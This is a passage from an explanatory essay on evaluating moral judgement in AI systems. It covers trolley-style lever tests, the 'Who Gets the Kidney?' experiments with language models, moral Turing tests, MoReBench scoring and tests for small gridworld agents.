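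| Pulls the blue lever if the side track has | Pulls the yellow lever if the side track has | What the answers depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 people | 0 or 2 people | How many people are on the side track |
| 0 people | 0 people | Whether anybody is on the side track |
| 0, 2 or 7 people | 0, 2 or 7 people | Neither feature |
| 0, 2 or 7 people | Never | Colour |
| 0 or 2 people | 0 people | People and colour |

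The first two patterns would count as evidence of judgement in the functional sense. The first fits the view that fewer deaths are better, and the second fits the view that we must not redirect a threat onto somebody else. The third system gives a popular answer when two people are on the side track, but it would also kill seven people to save five. The tester does not have to decide whether the first or second view is right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people.

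Six answers can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so a system that guessed would produce one of the first two about 3% of the time. If it also had to repeat the same pattern in a second layout, the probability would fall to 2/64², or about 0.05%.

A system could still produce the first pattern by a shortcut, such as never pulling the lever when it detects 7 people. To check for this, the tester can put 12 people on the main track and 7 on the side track. A system that compares the two groups should now pull the lever.

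Many systems choose partly at random, so the tester should run each case many times. Let *p(n, c)* be the proportion of runs in which the system pulls a lever of colour *c* with *n* people on the side track. Two averages then summarise the results:

$$D_{\text{people}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big[p(0,c)-p(7,c)\big]$$

$$D_{\text{colour}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{n}\big|p(n,\text{blue})-p(n,\text{yellow})\big|$$

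Ideally, $D_{\text{people}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{colour}}$ is 0. Suppose a system pulls the blue lever in 95%, 80% and 10% of runs as the number of people on the side track rises, and the yellow lever in 85%, 50% and 30%. Then $D_{\text{people}}$ is (0.85 + 0.55)/2 = 0.70 and $D_{\text{colour}}$ is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20)/3 = 0.20. The number of people affects the system's choice more than the colour does, but the colour has its largest effect when there are two people on the side track, which is the only real dilemma of the three cases.

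### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. People had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

In the first experiment, each model chose between patients in 14 pairs, 60 times per pair. The patients differed in age, drinks per day and number of dependents. Nine pairs isolated one trait and five combined several. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku even tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents.

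People departed from their group's most common choice in 17.31% of answers. The models departed from their own most common choices much less often, from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these figures compare many people with repeated answers from one model, and a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a deployed model represents the range of human opinion. That matters if one model advises many hospitals, but someone who always decides the same way may still be exercising judgement.

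The researchers then offered a coin flip as a third option, which tests indecision better because each person or model can choose it. People used it across most scenarios, but the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Rewording the option as "I need more information", or as a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, made little difference overall.

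The models may still have recognised a dilemma. In ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they do not want to accept agency. If so, some of the coin flips were a way to avoid judging. The Harvard Ash Center describes another study in which models called tragic trade-offs difficult but resolved them almost uniformly, whereas people in earlier research had chosen roughly at random. The models' talk of difficulty may well have been imitation, though a person can also agonise over a choice and make it the same way every time.

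A further experiment tested how the models weighed traits against one another. It used eight patient profiles that combined an age of 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and good health or skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people on all 28 pairs with each model's choices over 30 runs. People generally put age before drinking, but might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, as if following a strict ranking like the one behind MoralityGym's Morality Metric.

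A strict ranking might still be a considered moral view, but the models' answers were harder to defend when the researchers removed the earlier questions and answers from the chat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had put drinking before age, but now they put age before drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave answers that looked principled in the easier comparisons, but when they had to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, they picked whoever appeared as Patient A.

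Some models were less brittle. In the 14 original pairs, swapping the two patients' positions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference 36% of the time but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models may be even more stable.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. One of them, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 58% of the decisions in a separate test set before training and 77% afterwards. A simple decision tree reached 78%, so this level of agreement does not require much understanding. When the training data included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too, but they did not learn when people hesitate. More than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

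### The moral Turing test

Another test is to ask people whether they can tell a machine's moral judgements from a human's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) traces this "moral Turing test" to Allen and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that a morally competent machine should produce judgements indistinguishable from human ones. They also suggested a comparative version, which a machine passes if people rate its responses as at least as moral as a human's.

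In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on 286 US adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best-rated answer from a pool of 68 undergraduates.

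The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue, but found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The researchers then explained that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked the participants to identify it. They were correct 58% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

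GPT-4's failure to pass as human does not show that it reasoned badly. About 70% of participants said the passages differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped participants identify them.

The preference for GPT-4 is equally hard to interpret. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes it to style. Both explanations may be partly true, since people often judge an argument by how well somebody expresses it.

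Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people whether a human or a machine had written each justification for a moral or non-moral choice, and whether they agreed with it. People identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human justifications, and preferred the machine's in particularly difficult moral scenarios. Garcia and colleagues also found a systematic bias against AI. In a related 2024 experiment with 230 participants, people were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had written it.

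These findings are useful for understanding how people react to moral advice, but they concern the machine's performance rather than its judgement. The test would pass a perfect imitation and fail a competent machine that wrote in an unusual style. It would be more informative if participants first saw the machine answer several versions of the same case, so they could check whether its justifications changed when the relevant facts did.

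Researchers can also grade a justification directly. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) evaluate language models' moral reasoning as well as its outcomes. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% on integrating competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs, which is the skill a dilemma requires. Even so, Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best current models probably reason about morality better than the median human.

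### Testing small agents

Tests that vary one feature require only a choice, so they also suit small neural agents in dilemma environments. They work better there in one respect, because the designer of a gridworld has a record of every training episode and can hold some layouts back, whereas nobody can be certain that a language model has never read a similar case. Mirroring the grid serves the same purpose as swapping Patient A and Patient B. Tennant and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their small language model by reversing the action names.

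However, the network must receive the features being tested. The agent in PushOrSwitch receives no information about colour, so it would ignore the lever's colour only because its designer had left that information out. If the designer added colour but trained the agent only with blue levers, a yellow one might change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to morality. Training should therefore include both colours equally often for each number of people. The agent should also start next to the lever, so that the tester does not mistake clumsy movement for a choice not to pull it.

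Indecision is harder to test because the trolley keeps moving, so standing still leads to a definite outcome rather than a random one. A designer could add an action that hands the decision to a person, but the penalty for using it would determine how often the agent did so. If the agent loses 1 point for handing over, 3 for a wrong choice and none for a right one, it maximises reward by handing over whenever it estimates its chance of being wrong at more than one in three. If handing over loses 2 points, that threshold rises to two in three. Frequent requests for help may therefore reflect a low penalty more than recognition of a dilemma.

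The moral Turing test, changes of wording and grades for written justifications all depend on language. An agent that can only move, stay or interact gives no justification to grade. Researchers can partly make up for this by examining how the agent decides, which is easiest when its reasons are open to inspection, as in Dargasz's robot.

### What an answer depends on

A perfect result in the lever test would show only what the system's answers depend on. Kitchen scales respond to weight and ignore colour, but nobody thinks they understand weight. An agent trained with a penalty of one point per death could pass every time, as could the rewarded delivery robot if its reward for stopping were large enough. The test can therefore expose a shortcut, but not an optimiser whose reward tracks the relevant feature.

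Somebody also has to decide which features are relevant. This is easy for the colour of a lever but much harder for a patient's dependents, since reasonable people disagree about whether having children should improve your chances of getting a kidney. Haas and colleagues think developing evaluations for different cultures may take a global initiative.

The lever test also assumes that the moral standard stays the same throughout, so it could penalise an agent that judges in the most demanding sense. A person might go through the three blue cases first and pull the lever when there are 0 or 2 people on the side track. If she then concludes, before the yellow cases, that nobody may redirect a trolley onto anyone else, she will pull the yellow lever only when the side track is empty. Her answers will match the last row of the table, as if the colour had influenced her. Repeating the blue cases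 would distinguish her from someone influenced by colour, because she would now refuse to pull the blue lever when there were two people on the side track.
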